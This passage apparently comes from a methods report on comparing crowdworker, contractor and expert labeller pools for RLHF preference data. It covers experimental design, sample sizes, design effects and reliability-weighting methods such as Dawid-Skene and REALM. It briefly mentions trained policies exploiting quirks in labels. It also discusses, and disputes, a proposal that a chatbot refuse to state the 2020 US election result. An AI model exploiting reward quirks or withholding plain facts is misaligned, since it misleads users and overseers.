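It helps to try out a decision rule before using it. Jha decided to stop looking for a change in the model ranking if both the correlation between the experts' and the crowd's rankings and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded 0.9. The rankings matched exactly, but the interval reached down to 0.87, so the second condition strictly failed. The correlation was Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so a single swap lowers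 tau from 1 to (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87. No value in between is possible, so the rule allowed almost no swaps.

### Separating people from their training

A crossed design includes every combination of the things under study. To separate recruitment from training, researchers would recruit crowdworkers and contractors, then randomly choose half of each group for training. Suppose the four groups catch these shares of the factual errors that researchers have planted in answers:

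| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 74% |
| Contractors | 66% | 78% |

The usual comparison is between untrained crowdworkers and trained contractors, and here it would show an 18-point gap. In the full table, training added 14 points for crowdworkers and 12 for contractors, an average of 13. Recruiting contractors instead of crowdworkers added 6 points without training and 4 with it, an average of 5. Most of the gap therefore came from training, which an employer could also have given the crowdworkers.

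Training seems to help crowdworkers two points more than contractors, but this figure is much less certain than the averages. With four groups of equal size, its standard error is twice that of the average training effect, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many labels.

Random assignment only works if people stay in their groups. If training ends with a test and those who fail leave, the people who remain in the trained group will also be more able or more compliant. Researchers can avoid this by giving all four groups the test before training, or by keeping the labels of those who fail. They can't randomly assign people to be physicians, so a comparison between experts and lay people will always include other differences, such as age or education. They can still give experts and lay people the same training.

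Labellers in both pools should see the same items, instructions and interface during the same weeks. Each labeller should get the items in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones, and each answer should appear first about half the time. Pay is harder to decide, because equal hourly pay helps to separate differences between the people from the effect of pay, but an employer may want to know what each pool produces on its normal terms. If the pools are paid their normal rates, the researchers should say that the result reflects both the people and their pay.

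Labellers within a pool also differ in strictness, so it matters how researchers divide the work among them. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied the effect of this choice using nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Rankings were more repeatable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, as in Freitag and colleagues' study.

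Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, so that the fastest people don't dominate the results. For preference labels, the equivalent is for one person to make all the comparisons between models for a given prompt, though a different person can do the next prompt.

### Items that reveal errors, shortcuts and drift

A fair comparison also needs some test pairs that researchers construct themselves. They can pair a good answer with a copy of the same length and tone that gets one fact wrong, or with a padded copy that adds no information. Ordinary comparisons mix a preference for accuracy with a preference for length, and giving both kinds of pair to every pool lets researchers measure the two separately.

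Researchers should report results for items with planted errors separately from the main result, because planting more errors will widen the gap between careful and careless pools even if the pools themselves have not changed.

Each labeller should see some items twice, and others again with different wording or with the answers in the opposite order. Ghafouri and colleagues made small wording changes in a supplementary survey, and about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to items with the same meaning. But repeating items can't reveal whether people understand the question differently. A labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean informative can be as consistent as one who always takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labellers about how they interpret the criteria, and even a few interviews from each pool would help to explain a difference between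 the pools.

Anchor items are fixed comparisons included in every batch or given to every pool. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project tracked how often labellers preferred a baseline model's summaries to human-written ones, because standards might shift as new labellers joined and existing ones gained practice. Such drift could make a model seem better or worse when only the labellers had changed.

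Smaller drifts take more anchors to detect. If labellers are evenly split and a batch contains 100 anchors, the rate has a standard error of 5 points and the difference between two batches has one of about 7, so only a change of about 14 points or more would stand out. With 400 anchors per batch, a change of about 7 points would be enough. If the rate moves, researchers can recalculate it using only the labellers who worked on both batches. If their rate hasn't changed, the cause is probably turnover.

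Anchors can also help put win rates from two pools on one scale. Suppose a careful pool prefers the better model on the anchors 80% of the time and a hurried pool does so 74% of the time. The hurried pool's margin over 50% is 24 points, which is 0.8 times the careful pool's 30. If the pools differ only in noise, a win rate of 66% from the hurried pool corresponds to 70% from the careful one (50 + 16/0.8).

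The correction fails if the pools have different biases. Anchors also can't reveal a change in a preference they don't test. If the two answers in every anchor are equally long, labellers could develop a strong preference for longer answers and the anchor rate would stay the same.

### Keeping identities, ties and times

Many datasets can't support a comparison between pools because they lack the necessary data. Jha examined four and could use only two. PRISM gave each conversation to a single participant, so no two people had judged the same item. HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contained combined scores without the individual labels. Each person needs a permanent code that links all of their labels, but researchers don't need to publish names.

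Ties need to stay in the data too. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward-model training, reports that about 26% of the labels in MultiPref are ties, and it dropped them from both training and testing. Dropping ties is common practice, but it can distort a comparison between pools. Suppose crowdworkers call 10% of 1,000 items ties and experts call 35% ties. Dropping the ties leaves 900 crowd labels and 650 expert labels, and the experts' 650 probably include fewer close cases. The experts could look more accurate only because they declined to guess. It is safer to count a tie as a separate answer and show how the result changes under another rule, since the tie-breaking rule greatly affected Jha's reversal rates.

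Recording when each label was made lets researchers check whether working conditions affect judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. This might happen to labellers who read many messages about abuse or self-harm, or who came to preference labelling from a job in content moderation.

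If a fraction f of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall preference for that reply rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the gap in reward-model scores, but at β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the comforting reply over the other by about 11.

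These values are illustrations, and the hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing whether labels change as sessions get longer, as distressing prompts become more frequent, or when a vendor changes its rules. Much of this audit requires records that only companies hold.

A planned pilot study would test three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, and software would measure features such as how early a reply offers comfort. The pilot could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether labellers' stress affected a model. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the second version, so a change at that stage might reflect GPT-4o's ratings.

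Showing items in random order when comparing pools could test whether recent exposure to distressing items affects labellers' choices. By chance, some labellers will see several distressing items just before a neutral one, and others will reach the same neutral item after a dull stretch. If their choices on the neutral item differ on average, recent exposure is the likely reason. This would detect short-lived effects but not strain that builds up over months. If only the contractors also moderate violent content, the effects of long-term strain could still be mistaken for a general difference between contractors and crowdworkers.

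### Training on each pool and judging with both

Differences between labels matter to a developer mainly if they change the trained model. To test whether they do, researchers can train one reward model and one policy on each pool's labels, using the same items, number of labels, starting model and settings. They should repeat each training run several times, because even two runs on identical data can produce different models. Both pools then judge the outputs of every policy.

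Suppose the policies achieve these win rates against the starting model, and the researchers also check the facts in their answers:

| Source of training labels | Win rate, crowd judges | Win rate, contractor judges | Factual claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 66% | 55% | 70% |
| Contractors | 60% | 62% | 78% |

If each pool had judged only the policy trained on its own labels, the crowd's policy would have won by 66% to 62%. Averaged over both groups of judges, the policies are almost level, at 60.5% and 61%. A policy scores 6.5 points higher on average when its own pool judges it. The fact check favours the contractors' labels, but a developer who cares more about style might still choose the crowd's.

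Judging a policy only with the pool that labelled its training data makes the policy look better than it is, because the pool's preferences affect both the reward model and the final evaluation. New labels from that pool don't solve the problem, even if the reward model wasn't trained on them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress, but it applies to any bias that a pool's members share.

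Reward models need a similar table, but a low score may reflect noisy test labels. If a quarter of a pool's test labels were reversed at random, even a reward model that always identified the better answer would match only 75% of them. Researchers should therefore compare different reward models on the same pool's labels, not one reward model's scores on two pools.

Kern and colleagues filled in a complete table of this kind for their five versions of the tweet task. For each version, they collected three labels per tweet and trained ten copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 2,250 tweets. They then tested every model on another 750 tweets, using the labels from each of the five versions. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

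This result is reassuring about small changes of layout, but it is little evidence about different kinds of labeller, because all the participants came from one website and random assignment made the five groups similar. The models also only classified tweets, so the study did not test whether a policy trained on the labels would exploit quirks in them.

Training seems to have averaged out some of the noise in the hate speech labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from two versions, but 0.75 to 0.84 between the predictions of models trained on them. Pools whose individual labels differ a lot can therefore produce similar models.

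The independent check in the last column has to come from outside both pools. Researchers can run tests on code and look up the claims in factual answers. Where taste matters, a sample of the product's intended users can judge the answers, as long as they supplied no training labels and don't know which pool's labels trained which policy.

### How many items a comparison needs

When both pools label the same items, researchers can subtract one pool's result from the other's on each item. Some items are hard for everyone, and subtraction removes much of the variation this causes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same method for comparing two AI models on the same questions, for the same reason.

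Miller also gives a formula for the number of items. To detect a difference δ with 80% power, so that a real difference of that size would give a significant result four times out of five, a study at the usual 5% significance level needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance, across items, of the difference between the pools. Suppose each pool gives one label per item, with only the contractors right on 17.5% of items, only the crowdworkers right on 12.5%, and both right or both wrong on the other 70%. The contractors are then five percentage points more accurate, and V is about 0.30, the share of items on which exactly one pool is right. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.05², or about 940 shared items.

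If the pools labelled different items and were right 65% and 70% of the time, V would be 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.44, and the study would need about 1,370 items per pool. Having both pools label the same items cuts the total from about 2,740 labels to 1,880. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5 would take four times as many labels in either design.

A sample that is too small can leave a comparison inconclusive, as happened in Jha's work. In a first run, one AI judge agreed with the crowd 3.2 points more often than with the experts, but the confidence interval included zero and the result failed the rule that Jha had set. The result passed when Jha doubled the sample to match the one used for another judge. Jha reported both runs, which is important because enlarging a sample after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely.

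### Why a few busy labellers weaken a study

The figure of 940 assumes that each label is independent, but labels from one person share that person's habits. If everyone supplies m labels, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the correlation between labels from the same person (ρ) is 0.02 and a pool supplies 10,000 labels. If 1,000 people give 10 each, the design effect is 1.18 and the labels carry as much information as about 8,500 independent ones. If 20 people give 500 each, the design effect is about 11 and the equivalent number falls to about 910. This difference matters for projects like Anthropic's in 2022, where roughly 20 people supplied most of the early data.

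Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to people who share a vendor or working conditions. If 1,000 people each supply one label and work in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 within each group gives a design effect of 20.9, so the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling, and the true loss of information could be much smaller.

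Extra labels from the same few people eventually stop helping. Suppose individual accuracy varies within each pool with a standard deviation of five points, and everyone does an equal share of the work. The number of shared items needed to detect a five-point difference between the pools then depends heavily on how many people take part:

| People in each pool | Shared items needed |
|---|---|
| 15 | No number is enough |
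| 20 | About 4,300 |
| 50 | About 1,350 |
| 200 | About 1,000 |

With 15 people per pool, chance differences in who signed up already make the comparison too uncertain. Adding items measures those 15 people more precisely, but provides no information about others the employer might have hired.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of ignoring labellers' identities. They simulated two AI models by repeatedly sampling real labels, and altered 30% of one model's responses at random. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 labels, ignoring who gave each label made the evidence for a difference in accuracy look stronger than it was, giving a p-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045.

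In a second dataset, the same people had judged batches of 20 social media comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few sample sizes, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more labels per item. Riley and colleagues recommend one label per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with more labels each can give more reproducible results with fewer labels overall. Pandita and colleagues found that many measures worked best on the safety conversations with 40 or more labels per item.

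The advice on how many labels to collect per item differs partly because the studies had different tasks. Riley and colleagues ranked translation systems by their average scores, and for that purpose rating a new document helped more than rating the same document twice. Several of Pandita and colleagues' measures compare the full range of opinions on an item, which requires several labels per item. For comparing two pools' accuracy or win rates, one label per item from each pool is a sensible starting point. A smaller set of items with several labels from each pool can then be used to measure agreement within each pool.

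### A model with item and labeller effects

Real studies rarely give everyone the same workload, so a simple subtraction may not be enough. A mixed model estimates the effects together:

log-odds of a correct label = a + b × contractor + c × trained + d × contractor × trained + item effect + labeller effect

"Contractor" and "trained" are each 1 if they describe the labeller and 0 if not. The coefficient b is the advantage of untrained contractors over untrained crowdworkers, c is the effect of training on crowdworkers, and d is the extra effect of training on contractors. The item effect accounts for how hard each item is, and the labeller effect for how skilled each labeller is. For questions of taste, the same model can predict whether a labeller chooses the longer answer.

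*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes variation in labels to four sources: the difficulty of the item, a person's stable tendencies, passing influences such as tiredness, and a person's own interpretation of a particular item. This framework distinguishes a contractor who is generally strict from one who objects only to medical advice, even if their average labels are the same.

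Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later they reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own. When Chew and colleagues measured errors against the group's preferred label, the log-odds of an error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between people (0.30). When they instead counted an error only if someone later rejected their own explanation, the log-odds varied far more between people (1.19) than between items (0.05). The definition of an error therefore partly determines whether disagreement seems to come from the items or the people.

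With an average error rate of about 18%, a standard deviation of 0.30 corresponds to roughly four percentage points of accuracy. That makes the five points in the table of pool sizes plausible, although an estimate from four people is very rough. The figure for passing influences is even less reliable, because Chew and colleagues treated two ways of scoring the same answers as two trials instead of having people repeat the labelling task. They recommend that future studies use more labellers, shared items and real repeats of the task.

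Even a good model can't show why two labellers agree. Chew and colleagues note that labellers may agree because they learned from the same guidelines or use the same shortcut. This could easily happen with trained contractors, which is another reason to vary training separately from recruitment.

A sample large enough to show that raters agree slightly more than they would by chance may be too small to compare two pools. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculates that 200 conversations with five raters each give 80% power to detect an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. The same sample may not be able to distinguish two pools with correlations of 0.30 and 0.35.

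Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle much of the routine work. It uses long-established methods to run paired and clustered tests on evaluation results, but it can cluster results by labeller only if the labeller codes were recorded.

### Equal numbers and equal spending

A comparison with equal numbers of labels shows which pool's individual labels are more useful, but an employer usually wants to know which pool gives the better result for the same money, and the two answers may differ. Suppose crowd labels cost $0.50 each and contractor labels cost $2 each, plus $3,000 to screen and train the contractors. A budget of $10,000 buys 20,000 crowd labels or 3,500 contractor labels, a ratio of nearly six to one. With $100,000, the ratio falls to about four to one because the fixed cost is a smaller share of the budget.

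Researchers who train models can compare the pools at equal spending and at equal numbers of labels with little extra labelling. They train on each pool's full set of labels for the equal-spending test, then randomly cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one for the equal-number test. The costs should include checking, rejected work and the researchers' own time. An equal-spending result applies only to budgets of roughly the same size.

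### What to report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their labellers, records a "no" for training both when a paper rules it out and when it doesn't mention it. Readers of those papers face the same ambiguity, so authors should write "none" where a step didn't happen. A report on a comparison between pools should give:

- the quantity compared, the smallest difference that matters, and the decision rule, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
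- where each pool came from, its members' language skills and professional knowledge, and how many people took and failed any test
- the full instructions, screenshots of the interface, hours of training, kind of feedback, hourly pay and time limits for each pool
- how the researchers chose the items, and how many were repeats, planted errors, length tests or anchors
- the number of people in each pool and the share of labels from the busiest ten
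- the treatment of ties and split votes, with the result under at least one other rule
- agreement within each pool, between pools and between a person's own repeated labels
- every cell of the train-by-evaluate table, including the independent check and the number of training runs
- confidence intervals that allow for differences between both items and labellers
- the total cost of each pool, and results for equal numbers of labels as well as equal spending
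- the individual labels, with anonymous labeller codes and times, if the labellers have consented

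## Choosing a pool and combining labels from several

Suppose a fair comparison shows that contractors catch more factual errors, but crowdworkers' choices are closer to those of the product's users. The employer still has to decide which matters more, based on what the labels are for.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that labellers can have any of three roles and that developers rarely say which one they intend.

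In the role Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with, because their own opinion is the standard. In the evidence role, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something, so they can't dismiss it just because they disagree. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or public opinion, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. In the authority role, labellers decide how the model should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, as a legislator's vote does.

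| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a question | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the share who chose each answer |
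| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Whatever rule is fair, often majority vote |

Trained contractors suit the extension role, and domain experts suit questions of fact. A broad crowd can provide evidence about public opinion if it resembles the public. None of the usual pools suits the authority role, because people choose to sign up for labelling work. The company also has to agree to follow the decisions of a panel in that role, because a panel is only advisory if the company can discard decisions it dislikes.

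The roles also call for different checks. High agreement is a good sign when labellers are meant to match one standard, but a representative sample of a divided public should disagree. An employer who drops the dissenters makes that sample less representative.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, but finds some mixing in both. OpenAI selected labellers who agreed with its researchers, but also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, knowledge the researchers might lack. The labellers had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and may have been unsure whose idea of harmless to apply. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains low agreement rates, a plausible but untested explanation.

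### A medical answer, a joke and a political question

According to Coyne, the right role depends mainly on what would make a label correct. That could be a fact, the opinion of some community, or nothing that reasonable people agree on.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone how much of a drug to take. Whether the dose is correct is a matter of fact, so labels on that question should serve as evidence and come from pharmacists or doctors. But patients are better judges of whether they could follow the advice, and the company may have its own policy on when to send people to a doctor. A single label for the "better" answer mixes these questions, so Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and choosing a suitable pool for each.

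Judging a joke for a colleague's retirement party also involves several questions. Coyne would let the company decide whether its chatbot sounds playful or formal, since style is part of its product, and trained contractors can apply that decision. Whether the joke is funny depends on the audience. If 60% of people prefer a dry joke and 40% a silly one, the correct answer is that split, which a majority vote would discard.

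Whether the joke is offensive also depends on the community, but here a representative sample may not be enough. If the joke mocks a group that makes up 3% of the population, a representative panel of 100 would include about three people from that group. Coyne distinguishes representative pools, which match the population's proportions, from diverse ones, which contain a wide range of people. A diverse pool is better at finding harms that only some people notice.

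Coyne's political example, whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, is assigned to the authority role. Coyne argues that refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though the result is a fact. This is the least convincing recommendation, because Joe Biden won and a panel that voted for silence would withhold a plain fact from everyone else. The authority role makes more sense for questions that facts don't settle, such as whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on abortion. Even then, somebody has to choose which population the panel is drawn from, and a panel of Americans has no obvious right to decide for users in India.

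Separate labels cost more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh a clear explanation against a correct dose. Coyne acknowledges both problems. But with ordinary preference labels, each labeller makes the same trade-off privately.

### Broad pools and the people missing from them

Broad pools are attractive because their members may resemble the people who will use the model, but many existing pools are far from representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that many preference judgements come from very few people, some of them inside the developer's organisation.

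Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily solve this. The review describes a dataset with contributions from over 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, but about half of the contributions were in English, 20% in German and 10% in Spanish. Meta recruited 15,000 people for its Community Alignment dataset through the polling company YouGov, but from only five countries. PRISM, the chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistencies, is more representative than many such samples, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Its participants are still English-speaking crowdworkers, from only one African country and two South American ones.

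Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced pool by weighting it, as Petrova and colleagues did with census data. Suppose people under 35 make up 60% of a pool of 1,000 but only 30% of the population. Each of their labels gets a weight of 0.5, and each label from an older person gets 1.75. The result has the right balance of ages, but it is only about as precise as one from 727 people:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,375 = 727

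Weighting can't supply the views of people who are missing altogether, such as those who don't speak English. Matching demographic groups also matches opinions only roughly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes panels or weights based on sortition (choosing people by lot) within demographic quotas, which it calls "imperfect proxies for values".

The more serious objection to a broad pool is that people who resemble the users aren't necessarily good at spotting mistakes. Wu and Aji's crowd barely penalised false statements, and a person who would believe a false answer is unlikely to mark it down. One reply is that a broad pool can judge whether an answer was clear or useful, while experts or automatic checks deal with accuracy. That works only if the developer collects the two kinds of label separately.

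Trained contractors and experts can catch more of those errors and apply one standard throughout. But that standard may be little more than the research team's taste, which the users never chose. Employers can answer that any model ends up with somebody's standard, and that people can at least criticise a written one. Critics can object to a particular rule in the *BeaverTails* guidelines, but they can't inspect the private standards of a thousand crowdworkers. Coyne adds that extension keeps responsibility with the company. This defence works well for published guidelines, but less well for standards that researchers pass on only in a private chat room.

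### Estimating reliability without known answers

An employer who has several labels for each comparison can take a majority vote, but that gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is without knowing any correct answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains this method and the many later ones based on it.

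Its simplest version gives each labeller one number, the probability p of choosing the better answer. Suppose labellers X, Y and Z judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60, Z is outvoted on 25, Y on 10 and X on five. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority vote as correct. X was then right 95% of the time, Y 90% and Z 75%.
2. Give each labeller a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 for X, 2.20 for Y and 1.10 for Z. For each pair, add the weights of those who chose A and subtract the weights of those who chose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the total is the log-odds that A is better.
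3. Re-estimate each labeller's accuracy as the average probability that their choices were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who disagreed | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Z | 25 | 98% | 99% |
| Y | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| X | 5 | 59% | 21% |

The final accuracies are 98% for X, 86% for Y and 71% for Z. On the five pairs where Y and Z outvoted X, the method now chooses X's label. It can do so because X agrees with Y on 85 pairs and with Z on 70, while Y and Z agree on only 65. If errors are independent, the person who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate.

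The full version estimates separate error rates for each possible true answer, so it can describe a labeller who calls too many pairs ties. With three options, it has to estimate six numbers per labeller instead of one, so it needs more labels from each person.

Dawid-Skene works on real crowd labels, at least where answers are right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues report that on three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, it had error rates of 30%, 12% and 7%, compared with 35%, 21% and 10% for majority voting. Not every rival method did as well, and one had an error rate of 49% on the third set, about what coin-flipping would give.

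### How a shared bias defeats the method

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that labellers make mistakes independently of one another, given the true answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people with similar training may break this assumption, which is a particular problem with trained contractors.

Suppose Y and Z always pick the longer answer, X always picks the better one, and the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. Y and Z agree every time, and X agrees with them on 60 pairs. The method would estimate that Y and Z are 100% accurate and X is 60% accurate, the reverse of their true accuracies. Some newer versions first look for groups of labellers who err together, but these versions have the same problem if most groups share the bias.

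Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated a pool in which one labeller was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. On one set of four-option questions, a model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one trained on majority-vote labels scored 43%. Few real pools have a majority of labellers who do worse than guessing, but a shortcut that most labellers share could have a similar effect.

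REALM, their own method, scored 57%. It estimates reliability while training the language model, using the formula

P(label) = β · P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

Here β is the labeller's reliability, P_model is the probability the model gives to that label, and K is the number of options. If β is 0.8, there are two options and the model gives A a probability of 90%, the labeller is expected to choose A 82% of the time. Training adjusts both the model and β to fit the labels. Because REALM compares people with the model rather than with each other, it needs only one label per item. It probably did better in the simulation because the model's initial predictions contained some information about the answers.

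REALM reached 92% accuracy, against 85% for ordinary training, on real crowd labels for whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, with one label per comment. The researchers had exaggerated the differences between workers by keeping only the 150 who matched the known answers best and the 150 who matched them worst. REALM made almost no difference on another dataset, whose trained raters were similar to each other in quality. This suggests that reliability weighting helps more with a mixed crowd than with a uniform team of contractors.

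Ghiasvand and colleagues tested classification and multiple-choice questions rather than preference labels. Their reliability estimates were also weakest with two options, the usual number in a preference label. On one two-option task, a labeller who was right 90% of the time got a β of only 0.28.

### When a minority view looks like error

Reliability weighting can penalise people for having different tastes. Suppose 70% of a large pool likes informal answers and 30% likes formal ones. On a quarter of the comparisons, this is what separates the answers, and the two groups want opposite things. On the rest they want the same thing, and everyone chooses as they intend 90% of the time. If the method takes the majority's view as the truth, the minority's estimated accuracy is

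0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Each minority member then gets a weight of 0.85, and each majority member gets 2.20. The minority would have lost the vote on formality anyway, but its members now count for less than half as much as majority members, even on questions of accuracy, where they are just as careful.

Reliability weighting therefore suits extension and questions of fact but is a poor way to measure public opinion. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to account for minority preferences when there is an ethical reason to do so, and attributes it partly to developers who treat disagreement as noise.

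Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the full Dawid-Skene model to preference labels. They also give disputed pairs less weight in training, with 0.5 for an evenly split pair and up to 1 for a unanimous one. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. They write that their assumed true preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but the method still discards pairs it classifies as ties and picks one winner for each of the rest, so a 70–30 difference in taste becomes a win for the majority with a reduced weight.

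A different approach is to learn several sets of preferences. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with four components on labels from about 100 crowdworkers, who had compared clips of simulated robots. The model had the best average results in walking, maze and manipulation tasks, though not on every individual task. But the mix of components depends on the clip rather than on who is judging it, so the model still produces one score for everybody, and a user with minority tastes would get the same robot as everyone else.

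### Learning whom to trust during training

Several recent methods estimate trust while they train on preferences. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate the probability that each label is correct as

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here η is the labeller's estimated reliability, and p is the probability that the policy currently gives to the labeller's choice. If p is 30%, a label from someone with 90% reliability gets a w of 0.79, and one from someone with 60% reliability gets 0.39. Training then treats the second label as probably wrong and pushes the policy mostly toward the response the labeller rejected. Each person's estimated reliability is the average w of their labels.

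RE-PO raised win rates by up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, and improved results on the real human labels in MultiPref. The proof that it recovers labellers' true reliability assumes that the policy's probabilities already match people's true preferences. A policy that has learned the crowd's preference for long answers would give a low p to anyone who chose a short one, and that person would lose influence.

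Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let trust in a labeller become negative, so that training reverses the labels of someone who is consistently wrong. In tests using only simulated labellers, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one who preferred the opposite, but never with one reliable labeller and three opponents. They describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". With real people, flipping a label could be worse than discarding it. If most labellers like long answers and one consistently prefers short ones, the method could count that person's choices as votes for length.

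Users' own comparisons are another source of labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and users know what they wanted from their own prompts. But they have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability

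½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 74% and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. That estimate is very rough for one person. With 50 comparisons, chance typically moves the 62% by about seven points and η by nearly 0.3.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with a reward model and random clicking because they had no real ones. Dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose each side equally often. The method also assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate. A real user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the developer would lose the kind of preference that users are best placed to report.

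### Expert review of selected items

Expert labels can correct errors in some of these methods. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a few known answers can improve Dawid-Skene's estimates. In the example where Y and Z always chose the longer answer, they were wrong on 40 of 100 pairs. An expert who checked ten of those pairs at random would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one error.

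Employers often send experts only the comparisons on which other labellers disagree. That would have found the problem in this example, because X dissented, but it misses every mistake that the whole pool shares. Suppose three crowdworkers judge each of 10,000 comparisons, agree on 8,000 and split on 2,000. Experts could review the 2,000 disputed comparisons and a random 400 of the unanimous ones. If they overturn 40 of the 400, about 800 of the unanimous labels are probably wrong, plausibly between 560 and 1,040. The employer can then look for what the 40 have in common, such as confident statements about medicine, and send the experts similar comparisons. At $20 per review, the 2,400 reviews would cost $48,000, while reviewing all 10,000 comparisons would cost $200,000.

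Experts often disagree with each other, as they did in MultiPref, so one expert's label isn't enough to establish a known answer. It is safer to have two experts review each selected item independently and to use the item for estimating reliability only if they agree. On questions of taste, even their agreement may show only what experts like.
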